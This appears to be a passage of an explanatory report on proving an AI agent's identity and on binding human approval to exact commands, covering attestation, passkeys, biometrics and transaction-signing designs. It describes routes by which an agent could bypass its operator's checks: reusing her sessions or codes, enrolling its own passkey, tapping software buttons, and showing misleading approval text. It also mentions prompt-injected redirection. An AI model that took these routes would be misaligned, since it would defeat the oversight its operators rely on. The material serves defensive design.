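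The attack does have practical obstacles. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence at the time that the attack had been used outside the laboratory.

A fix is unlikely to come soon. The weakness lies in how server processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it cannot change this on existing chips with a microcode update, a patch to the processor's internal instructions. An earlier design for consumer chips resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Instead, according to Chuang and colleagues, several affected projects have begun checking a machine's location or accepting only listed processors.

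### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Both manufacturers replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) stated that the research did not change its earlier position on these physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it did not plan to provide mitigations. However, Rezabek and colleagues explain that memory encryption is supposed to stop passive physical attacks, such as reading data from memory chips after the power goes off, but not active tampering with a running machine.

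For a firm with its own data centre, the reply is reasonable only if an attacker would need access to the firm's own servers. The firm already controls who enters the building, and someone with free access to its servers could do plenty of other damage. But the attacker does not need this access if the publishing service accepts a report from any up-to-date Intel chip. The attacker can then buy a server, extract its key, and forge a report with A's measurements and the attacker's own public key. The service would accept the attacker's machine as one that runs A's software.

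The firm therefore has to list its own chips, with TEE Anchor or something like it, and reject attestation reports from any others. An attacker would then have to tamper with one of those machines and control its kernel.

On a rented machine, the people with physical access work for the provider, and they may control the host's kernel too. Attestation still protects the firm against an intruder or a dishonest administrator who has only remote access. The firm depends on the provider's guards, hiring and reputation for protection against someone who can open the server. Rezabek and colleagues' economic argument is fairly convincing for a large provider acting as a company, but weaker for a single technician, who may have less to lose from the provider's bad press.

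The reply helps least where the machine's owner is unknown. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a valid attestation, because their users want to avoid trusting any operator. Chuang and colleagues broke the protections of several such systems. A model hosted on an anonymous participant's GPU would face the same risk. Dana's firm should therefore not accept A's key from such a machine, even if the attestation report appears valid.

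### What attestation can prove about a model

So far the reports have covered programs, but the same method can prove some properties of a model. Suppose the firm wants evidence that A's weights passed a safety test. It writes a test program, has it measured in a confidential virtual machine, and gives it the weights *W* and a set of test cases *T*. The program computes a result *r*, such as the number of cases in which the model obeyed a forged instruction, and puts

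*d* = H(*n* ‖ H(*W*) ‖ H(*T*) ‖ *r*)

into the report. Someone who receives *r* and the three other values can recompute *d*. If the report is valid, this program produced this result from these weights and these cases. The recipient never needs to see the weights, so a developer could prove a test result to a customer without handing over the model.

A training program could likewise attest that it produced weights with a given hash from a dataset with a given hash. A program that serves the model could attest that an answer came from weights with a certain hash, which would reveal whether a supplier had switched models. To link the answer to the test report, the serving program has to hash the weights it actually loads, and the verifier has to check that this hash matches the one in the report. If the model runs on a GPU, the connection between the CPU and GPU also has to be secure.

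The proof covers only what the program computed. An attestation that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeyed Leong's forged authority record would be correct, but the same model always obeyed the casual note, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the first result as proof of safety. A report can't prove that a model is honest or will refuse every impostor unless someone finds a program that can test for it. A forged report can also contain any test result the forger chooses.

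For Dana's firm, a property report is most useful as a condition for enrolling a key. The firm could refuse to enrol any instance whose weights differ from the ones it tested. This would stop A from publishing after somebody tampered with its model, but B would pass the same test with the same score.

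## What an operator knows, holds and is

Even a perfect attestation report for instance A doesn't show whether Dana gave the order. The publishing service has to check Dana herself, using something she knows, something she holds or a feature of her body. Security engineers call these authentication factors. Services normally use them to keep strangers out, but here they also have to keep out A, which may already have access to Dana's email, browser and files.

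### Three kinds of factor

| Factor | How a service checks it | What defeats it | Replacement after compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: password, PIN | Compares what Dana types with a stored record | Guessing, a fake sign-in page, Dana telling somebody | Dana picks a new one in a minute |
| Possession: security key, phone | Checks a code or signature from the device | Theft of the device, or a fake page that passes on its codes | The firm removes the old device and enrols another |
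| Biometric: face, fingerprint, voice | Measures similarity to a stored sample | A chance match, a forgery, a tampered camera feed | Dana cannot get a new face |

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a password to have at least 15 characters when it is the only factor, and at least 8 when there is a second factor. Services also have to limit wrong guesses. These rules make guessing impractical, but an attacker with a fake sign-in page can steal a long password as easily as a short one, and anyone who has the password can use it.

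A PIN that unlocks a security key is safer than its length suggests, because it never leaves the device. NIST allows at most ten wrong attempts in a row before the device locks. A thief guessing a random six-digit PIN therefore has a 10 in 1,000,000 chance (0.001%) of unlocking the device. For a four-digit PIN, the chance is 0.1%.

Possession factors differ in strength. An authenticator app computes a short code from the current time and a secret shared with the service, and Dana copies the code into the sign-in page. If the page is fake, its owner can enter the code on the real site seconds later. Using fake pages to steal credentials is called phishing, and NIST doesn't count any code that a person types as resistant to it. NIST bars emailed codes as a possession factor, partly because a password may be all that's needed to read them. It treats codes sent by text message or phone call as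 a weaker option whose risks each organisation has to assess. A security key signs a challenge instead, so Dana has no code to copy.

### How a passkey sign-in works

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the third version of the WebAuthn standard, became a formal recommendation on 25 August 2026. It covers passkeys on security keys, phones and laptops, and uses the term "authenticator" for whatever holds the private key.

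Suppose the publishing service is at `publish.example.com`. When Dana registered her security key there, the device created a key pair for that site, and the service stored the public key in her account. She signs in as follows, slightly simplified.

1. The service sends her browser a nonce, *n*.
2. The browser takes the page's address from its own encrypted connection and passes the site's name to the security key, along with a hash of *n* and the address.
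3. The security key looks for a private key registered under that name. If there is none, the sign-in fails.
4. Dana touches the security key and, if the service requires it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
5. The security key computes *s* = Sign(private key, site ‖ flags ‖ count ‖ H(*n* ‖ address)). The flags record what happened in step 4, and the count is the signature counter.
6. The service checks the signature, the nonce, the address and the flags.

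The browser supplies the site's name so that the check still works when Dana is fooled by a fake site. If she follows a link to `publish-example.com`, the page may look exactly right, but the browser asks her security key for a passkey under that name, and the key has none. The attacker could forward a nonce from the real service, but the service would reject any signature made for the fake site.

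A passkey registered for `example.com` also works at `login.example.com`. The new version of the standard also lets one passkey serve a limited set of related domains, as PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports. The firm should register the narrowest name it can for its publishing service, so that fewer pages can request a signature.

All this assumes that the browser gives the security key the true site name. According to W3C, the browser and the authenticator provide the protection together. If A can run programs on Dana's laptop, and the operating system lets those programs talk to the security key directly, A could give the key any site name. A would still need Dana to touch the key, but its blinking light doesn't tell her what she is signing in to.

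### The "user present" and "user verified" flags

The "user present" flag means somebody interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it. If Dana leaves her security key in her laptop, a colleague who touches the key also sets the flag.

The "user verified" flag means that the authenticator itself checked a PIN, a password or a biometric and accepted it. The service receives only a yes or no, not the fingerprint itself. According to W3C, the flag doesn't identify anyone, and two verified sign-ins with one passkey show only that the same "user" made both. That user can be several people, because some phones let more than one person enrol a fingerprint, and people share PINs. Gervais adds in *What proof of human presence must mean* (2026) that the flag does not show which kind of check took place.

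Both flags are also only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. W3C allows authenticators that consist entirely of software on an ordinary computer. Such software could break the standard by skipping the human gesture and setting both flags anyway, and its signatures would look the same to the service. Ganesan argues that an autonomous program cannot operate a passkey because each use requires a human gesture, which is true of a security key with a physical contact but not of this kind of software. If A could register a passkey from such an authenticator in Dana's name, every later sign-in would show a verified user even with nobody present.

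To rule this out, the service can require attestation at registration, in which the authenticator supplies a signed statement about its manufacturer and features. NIST recommends this for US federal agencies' internal systems but advises against requiring it on public websites, because many consumer devices can't provide it. A firm that buys security keys for its own engineers can choose ones that support it.

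Neither flag shows what Dana wanted to happen after she signed in, which requires her to approve the exact action.

### Synced and device-bound passkeys

Dana's phone maker or password manager copies a synced passkey to her other devices, so she keeps her access if she loses one of them. But someone who takes over her account with that provider may get the passkey too. If she uses a device-bound passkey instead, she needs a second one in case she loses the device.

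NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three levels, abbreviated AAL, for grading how a person signs in. Levels AL0 to AL3 in Ganesan's design instead grade how well an agent's key is protected.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum proof | One factor, such as a password | Two different factors | A private key that cannot leave its hardware, plus a PIN, password or biometric |
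| Phishing resistance | Optional | The service must offer it | Required |
| A deliberate act, such as a touch | Optional | Recommended | Required |
| Synced passkey | Allowed | Allowed with a PIN or biometric | Not allowed |
| Device-bound passkey | Allowed | Allowed with a PIN or biometric | Allowed with a PIN or biometric, on suitable hardware |
| Recommended time until the next sign-in | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

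A synced passkey resists fake login pages as well as a device-bound one does, and is much better than a password. It would be a sensible choice for the firm's ticket system. The risk that a passkey could be copied matters more for publishing, so the firm should require a device-bound one there. Ganesan also recommends device-bound passkeys for people who approve agents' actions.

AAL3 still leaves a risk with AI agents, though. NIST accepts embedded processors as well as separate devices, so the hardware can be a chip inside Dana's own laptop. If A works on that laptop, it may be able to get the chip to sign for it. A separate security key or phone is safer here, even at the same assurance level.

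Either kind of passkey takes some effort to cancel, because each site has its own key. Nobody can revoke all of Dana's passkeys at once, whereas an organisation can revoke certificates by adding them to a central list of invalid ones. NIST suggests routing access through one central sign-in, so that an administrator has fewer keys to remove after a theft.

### Matching a face on the phone or at the service

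A biometric check never finds an exact match, because lighting, angle and skin change between samples. Like the face check in the BAID system, it therefore accepts any sample whose similarity score reaches a threshold *τ*. Two error rates follow:

- false match rate = P(score ≥ *τ* | somebody else's sample)
- false non-match rate = P(score < *τ* | Dana's own sample)

Raising *τ* lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. A system that just meets both limits accepts one random stranger in 10,000 and rejects Dana one time in 20.

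The false match rate covers only impostors who present their own face, not those who have prepared a forgery. Biometrics also aren't secret, since anyone can photograph Dana's face and she leaves fingerprints on whatever she touches. For these reasons, NIST accepts a biometric only together with a physical device.

Where the comparison takes place matters a lot. If Dana's phone compares her face with a sample stored on the phone, a match only unlocks a private key, and the service receives a signature and a flag. An attacker then needs her phone as well as a forgery of her face, so it matters less that she can't replace her face if a forgery starts to circulate.

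With remote matching, the service compares images from a camera with its own stored sample. If the service doesn't require a registered device, a forgery may be all an attacker needs, and the attacker can try the same method on every employee from anywhere. NIST prefers local comparison because attacks on a central service can reach a larger scale. If the comparison is central, NIST requires the service to authenticate the camera, or the device that contains it, before the camera captures anything.

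The disadvantage of local matching is that the service can't check whose face the phone has enrolled, so it has to rely on the person who set up the phone.

### Forged faces and voices

In a presentation attack, somebody shows a forgery to a genuine sensor, for example by holding a mask or video of Dana up to the camera. Liveness detection looks for evidence that the sample comes from a living person present at that moment. NIST requires face recognition systems to defend against presentation attacks and recommends that fewer than 7% of impostors' attacks succeed in testing.

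That limit is 700 times the permitted false match rate. NIST also allows up to ten failed attempts in a row before the device imposes a delay. If a system let through exactly 7% of attacks and each attempt were independent, an attacker who had Dana's phone would succeed within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The true figure is probably lower, because a forgery that fails once will tend to fail again, and a good phone may do much better than NIST's limits. Even so, this risk is why the private key should provide most of the security.

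In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and sends synthetic or recorded video straight to the program that processes camera data. Liveness detection may not help, because a synthetic Dana can blink and turn her head on request. The better defence is evidence that the images came from a known camera, such as a signature made by the camera. BAID's face proof includes no such evidence.

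Some defences have been independently tested. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, reports that its system passed a test against deepfakes and injected media at Ingenium Biometrics, an accredited laboratory, in September 2025. The laboratory used the "High" level of a technical specification, CEN TS 18099. A pass means the product met the specification's criteria against the forgeries the laboratory tried. Dana's firm can't infer from it how often a forged video would succeed, and tools for making such videos have presumably improved since the test.

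NIST doesn't allow voice comparison as an authentication factor at all. Dana's firm should follow this rule, especially if A transcribes her meetings, because A then has hours of recordings it could use to imitate her. A phone call in which "Dana" confirms a release shouldn't count as proof, even if the voice sounds like hers.

### Factors the agent can produce

A factor normally counts as strong if strangers can't produce it. When Dana commands an AI system, the factor also has to be out of that system's reach. Suppose the publishing service receives some evidence *E*, such as a correct code. What the service learns depends on the ratio

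P(*E* | Dana took part) / P(*E* | A acted alone).

If A can read the code whenever it wants to, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is about 1 and the code is no evidence of whether Dana took part. A touch on a security key that she keeps in her pocket gives a very high ratio, because A cannot press it.

People regularly give their agents the means to bring this ratio down to 1. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, told NIST that the most pressing security threat to agent systems is people sharing their own passwords, API keys and session cookies with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the same habit and notes that it may make it hard for a service to distinguish the agent from the person. Both accounts rely on reports from the organizations' members and contacts, and neither measures how common the habit is.

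How much damage the sharing does depends on what A can reach.

| A's access | What A can produce alone | What still requires Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her email | Emailed codes and sign-in links | Her password, phone or security key |
| Sees her one-time codes | Codes from texts or an app | Her password, or a touch on her security key |
| Controls her browser | Anything that an open session allows | A new touch, if the service demands one |
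| Knows her password | The password, and whatever else it unlocks | Her phone or security key |

A can combine factors from different rows. If a service requires a password and an emailed code, and A has both, the service records a two-factor sign-in even though no person took part.

**Email.** Agents often need access to the inbox to do their jobs, so the firm can't simply forbid it. It can instead stop the publishing service from accepting anything sent there as proof of the operator's identity. NIST's reasons for banning emailed codes, interception and stolen passwords, predate most of these agents, but the ban solves this problem too.

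**One-time codes.** A code on Dana's phone is supposed to reach her through a separate channel from the sign-in page. NIST allows both channels to end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without her participation. An agent that reads her text messages and fills in web forms on her laptop creates such a leak. Dana also leaks the code if she pastes it into her chat with A because A asked for it.

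An agent that controls the browser can open the real site, so it doesn't need to fake the site's name. If Dana signed in at nine o'clock, A can use that session all day. The idle limits in NIST's levels don't help much, because an agent can keep the session active by sending a request every few minutes. At AAL3 the session still ends after 12 hours, but A could publish dozens of releases before then.

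A can also start a new sign-in and wait for Dana to touch her security key. If she is used to touching it whenever it blinks, she may complete a request she didn't make. NIST describes the deliberate touch as a way to make it harder for malware to use an authenticator without the owner's knowledge, but Dana may still misunderstand what her touch approves.

The gesture has to be physical, or at least happen on a device that A doesn't control, because an agent that operates the screen can tap a software button. NIST accepts such a tap as a deliberate act when a phone recognises its owner's face, which makes sense if only people can tap the button.

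**Passwords.** Suppose Dana gives A her laptop's PIN so that A can work overnight. NIST permits the same PIN to unlock the laptop and, as a separate operation, to activate the passkeys stored on it. A now knows the PIN for both, but can enter it at the passkey prompt only if the operating system accepts input there from other programs. A separate security key that needs a touch would still stop A.

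Dana may also give away secrets during a task. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask its user for more information. NIST warns that agents may use it to ask for credentials, and notes that requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance. Even without malicious intent, A may reach a sign-in page and ask Dana for whatever the page requires.

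Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports a talk by Dominic Forrest, iProov's chief technology officer, who argued that a passkey or password alone can't show whether a human or an agent gave the authorisation. His company has released an open specification for approvals that relies on proofs an agent can't obtain, such as a live face. He is right about passwords and about passkeys that software can operate, but less convincing about a separate security key, because A can't physically touch it. A live face is reliable proof only if A doesn't control the camera. If Dana looks into the webcam of a laptop that A controls, A may be able to replace the video.

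Dana's firm can do most of this by keeping the two identities separate. A should have its own credentials, as NIST recommends, so that it never needs Dana's. Dana's proof should go straight from her device to the publishing service, without passing through A. A should have no account on that device, no remote access to it and no way to press a button on it.

### Enrolment

A factor can only show that the person signing in is the one who enrolled. If somebody else's security key is registered under Dana's name, the system will accept that person as Dana even though the cryptography works correctly.

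This could happen most easily through a weak sign-in that already exists. W3C's registration example starts with a user who may have logged in with an old password. An agent that has Dana's password could log in the same way, create its own software passkey and register it. From then on it would sign in with that passkey, and the service's records would show a stronger sign-in method than before.

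NIST requires a person who wants to add a new factor to sign in first, either at the level where the new factor will be used or at the highest level the account currently supports, whichever is lower. An account that already has a device-bound passkey is well protected, because A would need that passkey to add another. But if the account has only a password, the password is enough to add a stronger factor, so the firm has to get the first strong factor to Dana by some other route.

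Handing an operator her credential in person works well for a small firm. For remote staff, W3C describes a version in which the employer mails a security key that already contains a device-bound passkey and sends a temporary PIN in a separate message, so neither a thief who intercepts the parcel nor an agent that reads the message has both.

Adding a second device gives attackers another opening. Dana can add a new phone by entering a code shown on her signed-in laptop, or the other way round. NIST limits such codes to one use and ten minutes and forbids sending them by email. It also warns that an attacker could trick someone into entering the attacker's code, which would attach the attacker's device to the victim's account. A could make the same mistake if Dana let it handle the prompts.

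A local biometric needs its own enrolment, which the service never sees. Dana's phone registers its public key with the publishing service, but the phone alone decides which fingerprints unlock that key. If her partner's fingerprint is also on the phone, her partner can sign in as Dana and the "user verified" flag will still be correct. As a related precaution, W3C says a service must not count the flag as a factor the first time a passkey reports a verified user, because the service has no established trust in the authenticator's check. W3C says the service should ask for another factor of similar strength before relying on the flag in future.

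NIST also requires services to keep a dated record of every factor attached to an account, and to notify the account's owner of each new one through a channel independent of the registration. If A sorts Dana's mail, that channel can't be her inbox, because a notice about a new passkey looks routine and A might file it away before she reads it.

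## Approving one exact command

Suppose Dana signs in to the publishing service at nine with a device-bound passkey, and at eleven a request to publish release 4.2 arrives under her account. Her sign-in doesn't prove that she ordered the release, because the request looks the same whether she clicked the button or A sent it from her open session. To show that she ordered it, her proof has to cover the command itself.

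Gervais separates three claims that products often combine under the label "human-approved": a biometric sample matched, a living person took part, and this person decided on a particular action. Even a perfect face check supports only the first two claims.

### Transaction binding

In transaction binding, Dana signs a description of one command, and the service carries out only a command that matches it. The description, *c*, needs at least six fields.

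| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Publish | Somebody uses the approval to delete the release |
| Target | The customers' download site | An approval meant for the test site puts the file in front of customers |
| Parameters | Release 4.2 and a hash of the file | A different file goes out under the same name |
| Requesting instance | A's public key | B uses an approval meant for A |
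| Time limit | Valid until 11:05 | Somebody finds and uses an old approval |
| Nonce | A fresh random value | One approval works twice |

Dana's device computes *s* = Sign(Dana's private key, H(*c*)). When A sends the request, the service writes its own description *c*′ of what it is about to do and checks *s* against H(*c*′). A change to any field changes the hash, so the check fails.

Both sides have to write the description exactly the same way, since an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash. HARP's *How It Works* describes a draft protocol for approving the work of coding agents, in which software therefore converts each plan or command into one fixed form before hashing it.

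*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds fields for the approver's name, the policy that requires approval and the number of approvals needed. In its example, a large bank transfer needs two approvals, and each expires after 15 minutes. The party that proposes an action may not approve it. The draft's designers checked these rules with automated tools, but the checks cover only the protocol's logic, not any program that implements it.

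### The payment precedent

European law already requires a form of transaction binding for many online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it dynamic linking. When a customer approves a payment, the bank has to ensure that

1. the customer knows the amount and the payee,
2. the approval produces a code specific to that amount and payee,
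3. the code the bank accepts corresponds to what the customer originally agreed to, and
4. any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The bank may accept each code only once. It must also protect the information on the customer's screen from alteration, because otherwise the customer could approve one payment while looking at the details of another. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. According to its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), digital signatures and one-time passwords can both be used.

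For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this rule doesn't fix how much each payee gets. If Dana approves €900 for one supplier and €100 for another, somebody could swap the amounts without changing the total or the list of payees. A firm that approves several commands together should sign the complete list of commands, with the parameters of each. One signature can also cover more commands than a person can check. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority mentions batches with thousands of account numbers.

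The regulation also lets banks skip the full procedure for some payments within limits the customer has already approved. A customer needs strong authentication to create or change a list of trusted payees, but later payments to those payees may go through without it. The same applies to a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee.

### Publishing release 4.2 with the Agent Authenticator

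The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, applies similar logic to AI agents. Dana approves standing limits once, in a signed statement called a mandate, and approves each high-risk action separately.

The design treats A and every program A starts as untrusted. The runtime launches A and controls its network connections. The authenticator, a separate background program, holds A's keys in secure hardware and decides whether to sign. Registration takes five steps.

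1. The runtime asks the publishing service to register A, and the service returns a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for A that works only with this service. It also produces an attestation that includes the nonce.
3. The authenticator shows Dana a draft mandate in plain language, on her laptop or phone.
4. Dana signs the mandate with her passkey. A passkey always signs a challenge, so the design uses the mandate's hash as the challenge, and existing passkeys work without modification.
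5. The service checks the attestation, the signature and the mandate. It then stores A's public key under Dana's account, as a credential that she can revoke without losing her own.

A's mandate might allow it to edit release notes and publish releases at `publish.example.com` until 31 December, but require fresh approval for each release. The mandate identifies A by a hash of A's public key, so B cannot use it with a different key. It also sets a minimum level of key protection on Ganesan's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL3. Dana's firm requires AL2, which means dedicated hardware.

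When A asks to publish release 4.2, the service sends a challenge, and the authenticator assembles a record called AgentData. The record contains the service's name and address, the challenge, A's credential, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and the action. Its `mb` flag means the action is within the mandate, and its `ha` flag means a human approved this specific action.

The runtime reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and supplies it for the signature, much as a browser does for a passkey. The model can request an action but cannot choose the address. If a planted instruction sends A to `publish-example.com`, the authenticator has no key for that site, so it cannot sign.

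For an edit to the release notes, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs at once. For a release, it first sends a summary of the action to Dana's phone. If she approves, her passkey signs the hash of this AgentData, and the authenticator attaches her signature. The `ha` flag alone would prove little, since software could set it.

The publishing service then makes nine checks, in this order.

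| Check | A request that would fail it |
|---|---|
| 1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it | B uses a key that the firm never registered |
| 2. The name and address are the service's own | Somebody forwards a request that A signed for another service |
| 3. The challenge is fresh and unused | Somebody resends Monday's request on Wednesday |
| 4. The signature is valid | A gateway changes "4.2" to "4.3" after A's key has signed |
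| 5. The counter has increased | A cloned virtual TPM signs with an old count |
| 6. The mandate matches the registered one and has not expired | A asks to publish in January |
| 7. The mandate permits the action | A asks to delete release 4.1 |
| 8. The assurance level satisfies the mandate and the service's own policy | A's key is in software |
| 9. Dana's approval is valid for this AgentData, where the action needs one | A asks to publish without asking Dana |

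A request that passes the checks gets a short-lived access token tied to A's key through DPoP. Dana approved one release, but if the token only grants permission to publish, A could use it for a second release before it expires. A standard DPoP proof also does not cover the body of the request. The firm should either put the file's hash in the token and accept the token only once, or have the service publish the file itself after the ninth check.

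The two flags also help with later audits. Gervais warns against recording an action as human-approved when it only fell within an earlier delegation. Here an auditor can tell the difference because the authenticator keeps a signed record of every action it allows or refuses, including whether Dana gave fresh approval.

Nobody has built the Agent Authenticator in full, and Ganesan reports no measurements of its speed, usability or deployment. The security analysis is informal and excludes attackers with administrator rights on the machine. Ganesan also compares the design with five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained the other two.

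The Shai-Hulud worm stole publishing credentials and inserted itself into packages that its victims maintained. Ganesan rates this attack as blocked because a person would have to approve every publication and the credentials would not work from other machines. This seems optimistic, because a worm on a maintainer's own computer could perhaps get its code into a release that the maintainer was about to approve anyway.

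### Sending the approval to a separate device

Ganesan's design relies on reaching Dana on a device that A does not control. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) is a standard for doing this. In its procedure, known as CIBA, a person uses a service on one device and approves on another. Its examples include a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer and a shopper who approves a payment by phone at the till.

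1. A's program sends a request to the firm's sign-in server and names Dana as the person to ask.
2. The server returns a reference number immediately and contacts Dana's phone.
3. Dana authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, A's program receives an access token. It can keep asking the server for the result, wait for a notification before collecting it, or have the server send the token directly.

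Dana's proof never passes through A, which is an improvement over approving in a window that A can operate. But basic CIBA authorises a token, not an exact command. Her phone may show only the binding message, an optional line of text that the requesting program supplies.

The binding message is meant only to show the shopper that the prompt on the phone belongs to the purchase at the till. Both devices display it, ideally with a random code. If A works overnight, Dana has no second screen to compare, and A's program may have written the message. Even with two screens, the comparison is weak. Gervais points out that NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask people to compare codes and approve, because they may approve without comparing.

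CIBA can optionally require the program to include a secret user code in its request before the server contacts the phone. This would stop a stranger from sending Dana unwanted prompts, but it would not stop A if she had given A the code so that it could ask her for approvals.

A developer can describe a specific action by combining CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for structured descriptions of what a token permits. *Asynchronous Authorization*, documentation from the sign-in vendor Auth0, recommends this combination for agents. In Auth0's version, requests expire after at most 300 seconds, and each must include a binding message of up to 64 characters. The structured details are optional, and if a developer omits them, Dana sees only the binding message. A SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal would exactly fill that message, but she couldn't interpret it.

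Auth0's phone software gets the text from Auth0's server rather than from the notification. This makes notifications harder to forge, but the server can still pass on a false description if the requesting program supplied one. Auth0 can also send approval requests by email, but it recommends push notifications because email is more vulnerable to phishing. Email would be an especially poor choice for Dana because A reads her inbox and could open the approval link.

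In March 2026, IBM, together with Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico, described a version that uses a hardware key. When an agent proposes a high-risk action, the approver receives a prompt such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and then taps the key. IBM claims that the tap clearly proves that a specific person authorised the action. The tap can prove approval of this transfer only if the challenge the key signs includes the amount and the vendor.

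### A display built from the action itself

Dana can't read a hash, so she decides by reading some text, *t*. Suppose A writes *t* = "publish release 4.2" but attaches a description *c* of a different file. Dana reads *t* and approves, her device signs H(*c*), and the service publishes the file described in *c*. The customers get the wrong program even though every signature is valid.

To prevent this, Dana's phone must compute the display from the action as *t* = R(*c*), where R is a fixed template in software that A cannot change. The publishing service sends *c* to the phone, which fills in the template from *c* and signs the hash of that same copy. A can add its reasons for wanting the release in a separate, clearly marked place, but it cannot alter the file or the destination that Dana sees.

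Gervais describes a draft W3C standard, Secure Payment Confirmation, that takes the same approach to web payments. The browser displays the payment details, and the signature covers them. The bank or other relying party then compares the signed details with the transaction it expects. This catches a merchant who gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser.

The display also needs to be on a device that an attacker cannot easily alter. Most security keys have no screen, so they sign whatever hash a browser or app passes to them. If that app runs on a laptop that A controls, A may be able to show Dana one release and have her sign another. A phone is better but still runs many other programs. For payments, the European Commission requires banks to use separated secure environments on multi-purpose devices like phones and to check that nobody has altered the software.

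A dedicated device with its own screen would go further. Foundation, a hardware company, has a proof of concept in which the device shows the requesting service, the action, the expiry time and the agent's mandate. So far it runs on a simulator.

Some products instead let the requester decide what the approver sees. Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* lets the requesting company compose a prompt with tables, images and attachments, and returns a checksum with the person's decision. The checksum can show that nobody changed the prompt, but not that the prompt was accurate. Tables, images and attachments can inform Dana better, but they also give a dishonest requester more ways to mislead her.

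*Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* (da Silva, 2026) describes how the company Tempo protects changes to its code. After a reviewer approves a change on the code-hosting site GitHub, Tempo's server checks that the review applies to the latest version. It then sends a prompt to the reviewer's Mac showing the repository, the change and the exact version. The reviewer touches the fingerprint sensor, and a key in the Mac's secure enclave signs the approval. The server allows only one open prompt per person so that reviewers don't confuse requests. The key stops working if the fingerprints enrolled on the Mac change.

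The signature covers an approval number, the decision, the device and the time, but not the code. The server's records link the approval number to a version of the code. This works as long as nobody tampers with the server, but an outsider could not prove from the signature alone which version the reviewer approved. Adding the version's hash to the signed data would fix that.

### Four ways an approval can go wrong

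**Replay.** If someone resends Dana's approval after the firm has withdrawn release 4.2, the service should find that the approval's nonce has already been used. *EP Authorization Receipts* makes an approval permanently unusable once someone has used or refused it. The service has to check the nonce and mark it as used in one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies that arrive together could both pass.

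A legitimate retry is harder to handle. Suppose A orders a payment, the bank makes it, and the connection fails before A receives confirmation. If A tries again, the bank rejects the approval because it has already been used. A then asks Dana for a new approval, she gives it, and the firm pays twice, each time with a valid approval. The documentation for Conductor, an open-source system for running multi-step jobs, recommends an idempotency key. This identifier stays the same across retries, so the service can recognise a job it has already done.

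**A parameter changed after approval.** In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes a hypothetical employee who approves a machinery purchase after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. The real employee gave the approval recently, but it no longer matches the purchase. Transaction binding ties the approval to a hash of the original order, so the changed order has a different hash and needs a new approval.

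Tsipursky would void an approval after any material change. For software, it is safer to void it after any change, because a single character can open a security hole and no program can reliably pick out the harmless edits. A must therefore go back to Dana even after correcting a spelling mistake. The approval also has to identify the file by its contents. If it names only a folder, somebody can replace the file there after Dana approves, so the service should hash the file it is about to publish, as in the Huawei researchers' tests.

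A fixed template removes A's summary, but the display can still mislead because some fields may contain words that A or an attacker chose, such as a file name, a release title or a payee's name. In those same tests, a plausible file name was enough to get a substitute document past a language model, and it might fool a person too. The display should therefore separate what the service has verified, such as which build system produced the file and when, from text that came with the request.

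**Dana may not understand an accurate display.** Even if her phone shows the right release number, destination and hash, she can't tell from them whether the program is safe to publish. The payment precedent is weakest here, because a customer learns most of what she needs to know from an amount and a payee, whereas a release can contain thousands of changed lines. The draft protocol HARP sends the whole artifact to the approver's phone, but it acknowledges that some changes by coding agents are difficult to inspect in full.

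A better screen helps somewhat. Tsipursky recommends showing the system and records affected, the exact change and its consequences, with a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else. For release 4.2, the service could add the test results and the differences from release 4.1. Tsipursky also suggests running simulations to measure whether employees notice when an agent quietly alters a term. Ganesan acknowledges that the Agent Authenticator needs user studies of this kind, and frequent prompts would probably make people less careful. Even if Dana reads everything, her approval cannot prove that she understood it, acted freely or decided wisely, as Gervais notes.

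### The Human Approval and Presence Specification

In September 2026 iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), an experimental set of rules for approving single actions. Under HAPS, a system pauses an agent's action, shows it to a person, obtains proof that the person is present and approves, and checks that proof before letting the action proceed. HAPS does not prescribe the type of proof. iProov released it with test data and a partial implementation, and invited criticism.

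In October iProov launched what it describes as the first service based on HAPS. The service works with Cerbos, a company whose software decides which actions need approval. When an action needs approval, iProov shows the named approver the exact action and checks their face. It then issues a signed credential that works once, for that action only. According to iProov, any change to the details blocks the action, and no agent can produce the credential on its own.

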